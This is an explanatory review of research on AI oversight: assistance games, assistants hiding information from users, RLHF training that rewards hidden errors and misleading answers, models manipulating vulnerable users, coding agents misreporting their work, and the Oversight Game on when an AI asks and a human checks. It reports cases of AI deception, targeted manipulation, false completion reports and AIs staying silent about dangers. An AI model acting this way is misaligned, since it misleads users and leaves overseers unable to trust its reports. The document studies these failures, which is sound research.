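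The proof makes no assumption about the human's judgement. Nayebi notes that it covers a person who chooses correctly with any fixed probability, as in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). This helps if the assistant's estimate of the person's reliability might be wrong. But the assistant would also wait for a decision from someone with poor judgement, such as the toddler in the car.

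Deference therefore does not ensure a good outcome. Suppose acting has a payoff of −2 and stopping has a payoff of −1. If the human approves everything, an assistant that always asks gets −2. Nayebi adds two conditions to guarantee an expected payoff of at least 0. The human must refuse whenever stopping looks better given what she knows, and immediate shutdown must have an expected payoff of at least 0.

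A real assistant would have to learn the five utilities from data. Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, shuts itself off, lies or incurs a caution penalty by

$$(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ measures how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total utility, and the $\Delta$s are the safety margins left by the weights. In the File Deletion example, the margins are 1, 3 and 1, so with a combined error of 0.01 the failure probability is at most about 2.3%. But $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ covers every possible history, including those absent from training, so a small average error is not enough. Larger weights widen the margins but also magnify errors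 in the utilities they multiply.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to assistants that create other agents, which must inherit the same utilities. This version needs much stronger conditions. Every margin must exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5),$$

so that no later reward can justify a failure now. The third margin is at most $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The discount factor $\gamma$ must therefore be below 1/9, which means that a reward loses at least eight-ninths of its value with each step of delay. Nayebi gives a looser limit of 1/3 and suggests capping the rewards when $\gamma$ is higher. The long-run guarantee of a benefit to the human is weaker still, because it requires the expected payoff after every safe history to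 be at least $B$, the highest payoff possible.

None of this protects an assistant if an attacker has rewritten its utilities. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, because one could build an agent that runs an arbitrary program and violates the conditions if and only if the program finishes. Nayebi also shows that a randomised test can check an agent in polynomial time if the check covers only a limited number of steps.

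## When an AI that shares the human's goal hides information

Assistants often control what their users see, because they filter lists, summarise manuals and decide what goes into a log. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant with the same payoff as its user sometimes gains by showing her less. In some games, every optimal policy pair requires the assistant to hide something.

### Observation interference

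An action interferes with observations if another action with the same effects and the same immediate reward would have been more informative for the human. An assistant that skips a slow diagnostic to finish a job on time is not interfering by this definition, because running the diagnostic would have delayed the job.

"More informative" has an exact meaning. Let $\hat P(\hat o \mid s)$ be the probability of the human's observation in state $s$ after the interfering action, and $P(o \mid s)$ the probability after the alternative. There must be a garbling $F$ that turns the second observation into the first,

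$$\hat P(\hat o \mid s) = \sum_{o} F(\hat o \mid o)\, P(o \mid s) \quad \text{for every } s,$$

and no garbling that does the reverse. Because the same $F$ works in every state, the human can apply it without knowing the state.

In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation succeeds half the time, and neither player can see the result without a log. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a shared reward of 1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. With logging off, the experiment's average reward is −1/2, so she does not run it and they get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and their average reward is 1/2. The optimal policy pair therefore avoids interference, which here would mean leaving logging off.

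This assistant has no private information, meaning that the human's observations determine its own. Emmons and colleagues prove that, under this condition, some optimal pair never uses an interfering action. The proof starts with any optimal pair that does not randomise and changes it in two ways:

1. Wherever the assistant would have interfered, it takes the more informative action instead.
2. The human applies $F$ to what she now sees, and acts as she would have acted on the garbled version.

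The state and the rewards develop exactly as before, so the new pair is optimal too. The human knows when to apply $F$ because she knows the assistant's policy and everything it has seen. If $F$ is random, she would also have to remember its earlier results, but the paper shows that a policy without this extra memory can produce the same behaviour.

### Hiding things to pass on what the assistant knows

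When the assistant has private information, the human may not be able to tell when it would have interfered, so the proof fails. Suppose she has asked for a list showing which of a software package's ten versions are available. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software. At least one version is both available and compatible, and she gets a reward of 1 if she installs such a version and 0 otherwise. The assistant cannot send her a message, but it can remove any set of versions from the list. It therefore has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ actions, and all of them except removing nothing count as interference.

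The assistant does best by removing exactly the incompatible versions. The human can then install anything on the list and earn a payoff of 1. If the assistant removes nothing, she has to guess. In the formal version of the example, all combinations with at least one working version are equally likely, so a guess from the full list succeeds about 53% of the time.

She makes the right choice even if she takes the filtered list at face value. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair in this game involves interference.

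The assistant no longer needs to hide information if it can tell her everything it knows without using any time or effort. She can then work out what it would have hidden and act accordingly, so the earlier proof applies again. But in practice, reading messages takes both, and people do not always understand what software tells them. Emmons and colleagues therefore expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

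### Why information still never hurts

Judging each action by itself makes the version list seem to conflict with the earlier rule that extra information never hurts a team that plays optimally.

A human who knows only that the assistant has removed some versions learns less than she would from the full list. If she also knows that its policy is to remove the incompatible ones, she can infer from the same short list which versions will work. She no longer knows whether a missing version is available, but she has learned something she couldn't have learned from the full list, so neither list is a garbling of the other.

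Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, for policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could follow another rule that has the same effects on the state and reward but makes the human's observation more informative to someone who knows which rule the assistant is following. Filtering the version list is interference by the first definition but not by the second. They prove that every game has an optimal pair without interference at the policy level, so the rule about information holds under the second definition.

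The proof again has the human imitate the garbling, but there may be infinitely many policies, so repeatedly replacing a policy with a more informative one might never end. Emmons and colleagues avoid this by choosing, at each step, one of the assistant's rules that belong to an optimal pair and leave the human least uncertain about the state, as measured by entropy. Such a rule exists because entropy varies continuously and the set of optimal rules is closed. A more informative rule would leave her less uncertain, and by the imitation argument it would also be optimal, which contradicts the choice.

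The policy-level definition has some odd consequences. For example, an assistant that knows a door is locked and does not try the handle counts as interfering, because a visible attempt would have shown the human that the door was locked.

### Hiding things to learn what the human wants

In the earlier example of a computing cluster, the human chooses a machine today and the assistant later chooses one for her, without knowing which type of processor she prefers. Choosing the right machine is worth 1 today and 10 later. If both of today's machines have ordinary processors, a human who picks her favourite reveals only which manufacturer she likes.

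The assistant can change the listing so that one of the two appears to be a graphics machine. Her choice then reveals the preference the assistant needs to know for its later choice. If each of her preferences is equally likely to go either way, an honest listing earns $1 + 5 = 6$ on average, because the assistant has to guess later. The false listing earns $\tfrac12 + 10 = 10.5$, because she chooses blindly between manufacturers but the assistant gets the later choice right.

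This is interference at both levels, since she can no longer tell a real graphics machine from a fake one. An optimal pair can avoid it only by using the code described earlier, in which she ignores which machine she would rather have today. This holds even if the assistant can send messages, because she has the information the assistant lacks. If both can send messages freely, neither the code nor the interference is necessary.

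The assistant could just ask the human if it had only one decision to make, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant that makes many decisions, and constant questions would burden the human.

### Hiding things to prevent mistakes

The last reason applies even if neither player has private information. It depends on how the human makes mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational human with history $h$ chooses action $a$ with probability

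$$\pi^H(a \mid h) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(h,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(h,a')}},$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the payoff she expects from the action and $\beta$ measures her rationality. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she chooses the best action more and more reliably. For any given $\beta$, she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

Suppose she has to run a command with one of two flags. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which flag is better. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4. For $\beta = 1$, the expected payoffs are

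$$\text{summary: } \frac{4e^4}{e^4+1} \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \frac12 \cdot \frac{7e^7}{e^7+1} + \frac12 \cdot \frac{e}{e+1} \approx 3.86.$$

When she reads in the manual that little is at stake, she picks the wrong flag 27% of the time, compared with less than 2% with the summary. The calculation does not account for the manual's length, which in practice would be another reason to prefer the summary.

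A less rational human does better with the manual. When $\beta$ is close to 0, a choice with a difference of $x$ between the options is worth about $x/2 + \beta x^2/4$. The average of $x^2$ is 25 with the manual and 16 with the summary, so knowing the stakes helps her concentrate on the important cases. With these payoffs, the summary becomes better once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that extra information never hurts if $\beta$ is small enough, but that hiding it is better for every sufficiently large $\beta$ if it reveals only how much better the best option is. The advantage of hiding it shrinks towards zero as she approaches perfect rationality.

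This result depends heavily on the Boltzmann model. A person who was careless about small stakes for a good reason, such as saving effort, would not benefit from an assistant that made every choice look moderately important.

### An experiment with five products

An assistant can communicate what it knows by hiding something from the human, but this can also destroy information that only she has. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated shopping game with five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees one quality of every product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, from none to four, and the human chooses among the rest with Boltzmann probabilities based on the quality she sees. The assistant's best strategy is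 to hide the products with the lowest expected value for the quality the human can't see, which is 0.5 when the assistant can't see it either.

They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. They varied the human's rationality $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 with an assistant that sees two qualities. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. When she was more rational, hiding too many products kept her from using what she knew. They also varied the number of qualities the assistant sees from none to five. An assistant that saw none only did harm by hiding products, and the more qualities it saw, the more it gained by hiding them.

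The extreme cases can be calculated exactly. In the table, a rational human always picks the product with the highest quality that she can see.

| Products hidden | Random human, assistant sees two | Rational human, assistant sees two | Rational human, assistant sees none | Rational human, assistant sees all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
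| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Even an assistant that sees every product's other quality should leave a rational human two or three products to choose from. Emmons and colleagues note that this result comes from only one game and that they have not tested it with real people.

### When training rewards hidden errors

The hiding described so far benefits the human, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, can produce hiding that does not. In RLHF, people compare examples of an AI's behaviour, a learned reward function predicts which they will prefer, and further training makes the AI maximise this reward.

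Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when the people who compare examples cannot see everything the AI does. A rater sees a record $o$ and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what really happened, $s$. If $G(s)$ is the true total reward, the record looks to her as if it is worth

$$V(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

and her choices between records are Boltzmann-rational in $V$. Standard RLHF assumes that she has seen everything. If the state determines what she sees, it therefore learns to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $V$, instead of the true expected reward $J$.

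In their example, an assistant installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. For illustration, suppose that skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure that appears in the log is worth $-5$, and a hidden failure is worth $-6$ because someone has to track it down later. A rater who sees an empty log assigns probability $p$ to a hidden failure and $1-p$ to a skipped installation, so she values the outcome at $-6p$ on average. This is better than $-5$ unless $p$ is at least $5/6$. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so an assistant trained on her ratings learns to suppress them unless $p$ is that high.

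Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and the user does not want a long log. If raters suspect that silence means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce the log anyway.

Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification, and prove that at least one must occur whenever RLHF and the true objective recommend different policies. The reason is simple. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's results, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

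$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than a truly optimal policy, so the difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. Either $E^+$ must have risen, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ must have fallen in a way that reduced the true reward, which is overjustification.

An optimal policy pair avoids this because the human's policy takes the assistant's into account. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ would also vanish in RLHF if the rater knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. A more practical remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what raters see and believe. This correction led to the optimal policy in three of four small tests where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors, because a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or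 not errors were suppressed, and so no amount of feedback can reveal whether they value the two differently.

### What trained and deployed models do

The best-known experiment on this question is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After the model was trained with RLHF, people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems, while the model got no better at the tasks.

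Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's training program had cut most of the texts so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers, saw none of the text. When they supplied the full texts and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that feedback can reward misleading answers. Their criticism also fits the theory of Lang and colleagues, since a judge that cannot see the text can reward only what sounds right. But the original study's figures are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

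Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a case that is closer to an assistance game. A shopping assistant sees a table of product features, and the customer has to rely on what it says. When simulated customers rated the conversation as soon as it ended, training on their ratings (RLHF) raised their satisfaction but pushed the true value of their purchases below zero. One trained model falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When customers first saw a simulated outcome of their purchase, training raised both satisfaction and true value. The assistant's words cannot change that outcome, so it gains nothing by making the product sound better. *RLHS* also reports better results for this method in a study with real users. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied the same RLHF models and found further evidence that RLHF makes models more indifferent to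 the truth.

Misleading behaviour can also be selective. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An overseer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

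For deployed assistants, the best evidence comes from programming. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Objections of all kinds became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share that concerned false reports grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and claims of completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure.

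Developers do not notice every false report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after a challenge, 69.3% overstated success. One agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version. An automatic detector that compares reports with the records caught 87% of the bad claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were bad.

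Many of these reports may be honest mistakes. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a test in which agents add features to software in stages, the agents failed to notice their earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. An agent that does not know about an error cannot be hiding it. In the model, it has no private information about the error, so the remedy is better checking by the agent rather than a change in its incentives.

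### Telling helpful hiding from harmful hiding

When a version is missing from a software list, the user cannot tell whether the assistant removed it because it was incompatible or because it would have been troublesome to install. To find out, she would have to see the unfiltered list and learn how the assistant chooses what to remove. A detector that compares reports with records can find false statements, but a list with missing entries may not contain any false statements.

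A human who knows the game and the assistant's policy can keep her beliefs calibrated even when the assistant interferes. Suppose each version is available with probability 1/2 and, independently, compatible with probability 1/2. The assistant shows her only versions that are both, so a missing version is still available with probability

$$\frac{1/4}{3/4} = \frac13.$$

She can calculate this probability if she knows the policy, but if she takes the list at face value, she thinks it is 0. The mistake is harmless if she only wants something that works, but not if she uses the list to tell a colleague which versions exist. Emmons and colleagues call hiding information "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the policy becomes less certain but is not misled.

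The definition of interference also leaves out some false information. If the assistant in the File Deletion Game can swap the two version numbers on the human's screen, it can do so whenever it has legacy code, and ask for approval every time. A human who approves whenever the screen shows 2.0 will then approve exactly the compatible code, and the pair earns 2 instead of 7/4. The swapped display is false, but it isn't interference, because anyone who knows about the swap can reverse it. An overseer who looked only for lost information would miss the swap.

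Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose any interference and let users override it. Their theorems also imply that if messages in both directions carry no penalty and are easy to understand, an assistant that shares the human's goal does not need to hide anything from a human who plays her part well. If the assistant still hides information, that would call for another explanation, such as that it is protecting her from her own mistakes or pursuing a different goal. But hiding would not prove bad intent, because the theorems guarantee only that some optimal policy pair avoids it, and other optimal pairs may not.

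Researchers can also test directly whether a model's goal differs from the human's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to change what a model believes its grader wants separately from what it believes its users want. If the model then follows the grader, its behaviour cannot be explained as an attempt to help its users.

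## When the AI should ask and when the human should check

Someone who supervises an AI agent all day cannot study every action it proposes. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), users who check every step gain little from having an agent, while those who check only at the end may have to search the whole history for a mistake and redo everything after it. Participants in the paper's preliminary study were content to check less often when the agent was accurate.

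Extra questions can also make the answers worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. The second gets so used to approving requests that they are likely to approve a harmful one late in the sequence. In the paper's model of a tiring reviewer, the safest AI asks about only some of its actions. The result comes from modelling on scored data and has not been tested on people.

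### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game*, which Overman and Bayati presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, models supervision that is repeated and costly. At every step, a trained agent with a fixed policy $\sigma$ proposes an action. Two players then choose simultaneously. The AI either plays, which means it goes ahead, or asks. The human either trusts the AI or oversees it. Their choices determine what happens:

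| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | proposed action | proposed action |
| AI asks | proposed action | human's correction |

The correction may keep the proposed action, replace it or shut the system down. The players can have different rewards, but in the main version they share the reward

$$R = -\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{unsafe action}] - c_{\text{ask}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{AI asks}] - c_{\text{over}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{human oversees}].$$

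The policy $\sigma$ performs the task, and this reward does not depend on how well it does so. A designer therefore needs to specify only a list of unsafe actions and the three penalties. If each correction lowers the value of the task by at most $\varepsilon$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

In one of the experiments, $\lambda$ is 50 and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. Suppose the agent proposes an unsafe action that the human would correct. The reward for that step is then:

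| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome requires the AI to ask and the human to oversee, but playing and trusting is also an equilibrium. If the human never oversees, asking only lowers the payoff by 0.1, and if the AI never asks, oversight is wasted. This is true at every step, so "never ask, never oversee" is an equilibrium of the whole game, however large $\lambda$ is.

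### When the AI's gain is also the human's

The main theorem concerns Markov potential games, in which a single function $\Phi$ captures every player's incentives. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, gave the definition that Overman and Bayati use. Let $V^A_s$ and $V^H_s$ be the AI's and the human's expected discounted rewards from state $s$. Whenever the AI changes its policy from $\pi^A$ to $\hat\pi^A$ and the human's policy stays the same, we must have

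$$V^A_s(\pi^H, \hat\pi^A) - V^A_s(\pi^H, \pi^A) = \Phi_s(\pi^H, \hat\pi^A) - \Phi_s(\pi^H, \pi^A).$$

The same must hold for $V^H_s$ when only the human changes her policy.

Each player's value is then the sum of $\Phi_s$ and a private term that the player cannot influence, $U^A_s(\pi^H)$ for the AI and $U^H_s(\pi^A)$ for the human. Every fully observed game with a common payoff qualifies, because $\Phi$ can be the common value and the private terms can be zero. Other games are harder to classify. Leonardos and colleagues construct some that satisfy the potential condition within each state but fail it overall, because actions also affect which state comes next.

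Now suppose the AI switches from asking to playing in one state, while the human's policy stays fixed. Overman and Bayati prove that if the switch does not lower the AI's value, it does not lower the human's value either. The theorem needs two conditions:

- The game is a Markov potential game.
- The human's private term $U^H$ does not fall when the AI stops asking. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

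The AI's private term depends only on the human's policy, so the switch cannot change it. The change in the AI's value therefore equals the change in $\Phi$, which cannot be negative. The human's value changes by the same amount plus the change in $U^H$, which is nonnegative by the second condition. That condition could fail if the human dislikes unapproved actions and the AI does not.

When the players share a payoff, both conditions hold and the theorem is trivial, because they have the same value. The theorem is more informative when their payoffs differ. For example, suppose the human's only correction is to shut the system down, which is worth 0 to both players, and asking does not itself lower the AI's payoff. If the AI gains by not asking, the action must be worth more than 0 to it. If the action is worth at least as much to the human as to the AI, the human gains too.

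A weaker guarantee holds if the payoffs are nearly equal. Suppose each player's reward at every step is a shared amount plus a private amount between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. Each player's value then differs from the shared part's value by at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. The argument compares two policies for each of two players, so the errors add up to four times this amount. If the AI gains from a switch to playing, the human therefore loses at most

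$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

In a version of the experiment with unequal costs, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound is 200, equivalent to four unsafe actions.

### A local guarantee can end in disaster

The theorem compares two AI policies while the human's policy stays fixed. In the table of rewards for an unsafe step, if the AI asks but the human trusts it anyway, both players get −50.1. If the AI switches to playing, both gain 0.1, as the theorem guarantees. This puts them at the bad equilibrium, with a reward of −50, although they would get −0.2 if the AI asked and the human oversaw.

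Overman and Bayati also consider pairs of policies that never take an unsafe action. If any such pairs exist, then in one with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing, neither player can do better by changing only their own policy, unless the change makes the pair unsafe. This shows that a good pair exists, but not that the players will find it.

A large penalty can make every optimal pair safe, but the published threshold for $\lambda$ needs a correction. Its proof counts every violation at full weight, although discounting shrinks the penalty for a late one. Let $d$ be the smallest expected discounted number of violations under any unsafe deterministic pair. The same argument then works for deterministic pairs if

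$$\lambda > \frac{c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\gamma)\,d}.$$

Even this does not remove the equilibrium in which the AI never asks.

In independent policy gradient, each player repeatedly adjusts its own policy in the direction that raises its own value. Leonardos and colleagues prove that in a Markov potential game this process reaches a pair of policies in which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. The number of iterations required is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ with exact gradients, or $1/\varepsilon^6$ with gradients estimated from samples. The proof does not guarantee that the pair is optimal, and Garrido-Merchán shows that the gap between a poor equilibrium and the optimum can be arbitrarily large, even when the players share a common payoff.

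The payoffs of the Oversight Game do favour the good equilibrium. If the human oversees an unsafe step with probability $p$, asking gains the AI $p\lambda - c_{\text{ask}}$. With $\lambda = 50$ and a cost of 0.1, asking is better whenever $p$ is above 0.2%. Garrido-Merchán reports that independent learners who explore often settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer choice when each player is unsure what the other will do. In a game with two equilibria like this one, it is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. At an unsafe step, asking and overseeing is risk-dominant if

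$$(\lambda - c_{\text{ask}})(\lambda - c_{\text{over}}) > c_{\text{ask}}\,c_{\text{over}},$$

which simplifies to $\lambda > c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}}$. Oversight is therefore risk-dominant exactly when it is worth its cost. But if the human has stopped checking altogether, the AI has no reason to start asking.

### Two experiments

Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a gridworld of 10 by 12 cells. They trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava in three places on its route without retraining it. The human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so a correction was a random safe move. At first, the AI asked about half the time and the human oversaw about half the time. Within 2,500 training iterations, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero. By the end of training, the players intervened in 28.2% of steps, and the agent still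 reached the goal.

In the version with unequal penalties, only the AI was penalised for asking (0.05) and only the human for overseeing (0.5). The AI asked in about 40% of steps and the human oversaw in about 32%. There were again no violations, which is much better than what the bound of 200 guarantees.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email or a payment service. In one, a user wants their smart lock to admit everyone they invited to a party. The assistant might pick the wrong people or give guests permanent access. Overman and Bayati used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn each scenario into a small decision problem with safe and risky steps, and set the costs of asking and overseeing at 3 each.

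In the party scenario, never checking has an average payoff of −32, and checking every step has one of about −18. Checking only the two risky steps yields about 10.5 if each check reduces the payoff by 6 and the first one halts the task 30% of the time. The published figure of 21 appears to include the penalty for only one check and no chance of halting.

Language models with 30 billion parameters played both the human and the AI. They shared a frozen base model, but each had its own small set of trainable weights and learned independently. Over ten training runs, the average reward on 30 unseen scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4.

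| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% |
| Human model oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
| AI asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Human model oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |

The models' prompts already told them to ask or oversee when an action was risky or the task was ambiguous, and they mostly learned to stop checking safe steps. The experiment shows that two models can coordinate without exchanging messages, but it doesn't show that a person would stay attentive. *The Oversight Game* warns in its lay summary that people who are asked too often stop giving useful answers, but in the game the hundredth question carries the same penalty as the first.

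The game also leaves out two features of real supervision. Both players see the state, so the AI never knows about a danger that is hidden from the human. The human also cannot override an AI that does not ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule so they could study when an AI would accept oversight voluntarily.

### When both sides have private information

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the same four choices and the shared reward but gives each player private information. The human knows her own preferences, $\theta$, and the AI knows $\omega$, which determines how good its proposals are. Neither parameter changes. The game is a contextual bandit, meaning that each round presents a new, randomly drawn situation that earlier actions do not affect.

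Both players see the situation, the proposed action, whether the AI asked, which action went ahead and what resulted. The AI learns whether the human chose to trust or oversee only if it asked, because otherwise her choice has no effect. The AI does not see the numerical reward, which would reveal information about the human's preferences.

The players can therefore keep a common belief $\mu_t(\theta, \omega)$, the kind of belief that a coordinator with only common information would use. After each round, they update it by Bayes' rule:

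$$\mu_{t+1}(\theta,\omega) \propto \mu_t(\theta,\omega)\; P(a^A_t \mid \omega)\; P(a^H_t, e_t \mid \theta)\; O_\omega(o_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $a^A_t$ and $a^H_t$ are the players' choices, $e_t$ is any correction, $a_t$ is the action carried out in situation $s_t$, and $O_\omega$ is the probability of the result $o_t$. The human's factor is omitted if the AI did not ask, and the last factor is omitted after a shutdown. Each player then adds its own private information to the common belief.

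In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot offers to fetch an item from a high shelf. The shelf is damaged with probability 0.3, and only the robot's sensors can detect this. The operator is cautious with probability 0.5. For a cautious operator, fetching the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. An operator who is not cautious never prefers to stop the robot. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, and overseeing does not change it. An operator who oversees can only accept the action or stop it.

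Tong takes an optimal policy pair as the solution. In a single round, this pair has the robot ask only if the shelf is damaged, and a cautious operator stops it whenever it asks. The following table, computed from Tong's numbers, shows how much each pair gains compared with never asking:

| | Operator always trusts | Cautious operator stops the robot if it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot never asks | 0 | 0 |
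| Robot asks if the shelf is damaged | −30 | +96 |
| Robot always asks | −100 | −124.5 |

Here too, it is an equilibrium for the robot never to ask and the operator always to trust it. A cautious operator who ignores what a question implies will trust the robot, because fetching the item is worth $0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$ on average. The robot predicts she will not stop it, so it does not ask, even when it knows the shelf is damaged.

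In the optimal pair, the robot's decision to ask depends on how likely the operator is to be cautious, not on how common damaged shelves are, because the robot already knows that this shelf is damaged. Asking is worthwhile if the probability that she is cautious exceeds $100/840 \approx 0.12$. An operator who ignores what the question implies will oversee only if the probability of damage also exceeds $430/1270 \approx 0.34$. Ignoring the question lowers the expected payoff by about 108 per round just below this second threshold, and by nothing just above it.

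### Learning from accidents or from questions

Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn about the danger even if she ignores questions at first. Suppose the robot keeps going ahead with the same kind of action. If the danger is real, each result adds an average of

$$\eta = \sum_o O_{\text{damaged}}(o)\,\log\frac{O_{\text{damaged}}(o)}{O_{\text{sound}}(o)}$$

to the logarithm of the odds she gives it. Let $L$ be the distance from her initial log-odds to the level at which she starts to oversee, and let $M$ be the largest possible increase from one result. Tong proves that the expected number of rounds until she oversees is between $L/\eta$ and $(L+M)/\eta$, provided that every result that is possible with one kind of shelf is also possible with the other.

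The warehouse does not meet this condition, because stacks topple only from damaged shelves, but she learns even faster there. One attempt at a damaged shelf is always enough. Even the mildest result, a normal pick followed by some instability, raises her probability of damage from 0.30 to 0.46.

The robot could instead ask whenever the shelf is damaged. Tong studies an operator who reacts to a question only from the next round onwards. The robot's first question then fails to stop the action but convinces her of the danger. Let $b$ be the probability that she is cautious. Given that the shelf is damaged and overseeing is free, this policy beats never asking by

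$$\frac{840\,\gamma b - 100}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the advantage is 2,780.

Tong leaves open whether asking at once is better than learning from results, but in the warehouse example it is worse. The first attempt goes ahead either way, and its result alone makes a cautious operator oversee from then on, so the robot would save 100 by staying silent in the first round and asking only afterwards. An operator who understood the question immediately would do much better, because she could prevent the first accident.

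Tong's results are mathematical proofs, illustrated by the warehouse calculation, and have not been tested in simulations or with people. The exact thresholds hold only when each player's private information has two possible values and is independent of the other player's under the prior. Nobody has yet found the optimal policy pair for many rounds, or extended the analysis to a world that changes with the players' actions.

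### Does an AI that knows more ask at the right times?

The Oversight Game cannot fully explain when the AI should ask and when the human should check. In its gridworld, the agent knew the route better than its overseer, but both could see the lava. They learned when to intervene because each could recognise the danger and adjust to the other's behaviour.

In Tong's game, the AI asks at the right times if the human treats its questions as evidence. If she does not, the AI may stay silent about a danger only it can see, and the local guarantee still holds. For example, if the operator always trusts the robot, both players' expected payoff rises by 30 when the robot stops asking about damaged shelves, even though every damaged stack is still at risk. Only a guarantee about the optimal policy pair rules this out, and it requires both players to know what a question means.

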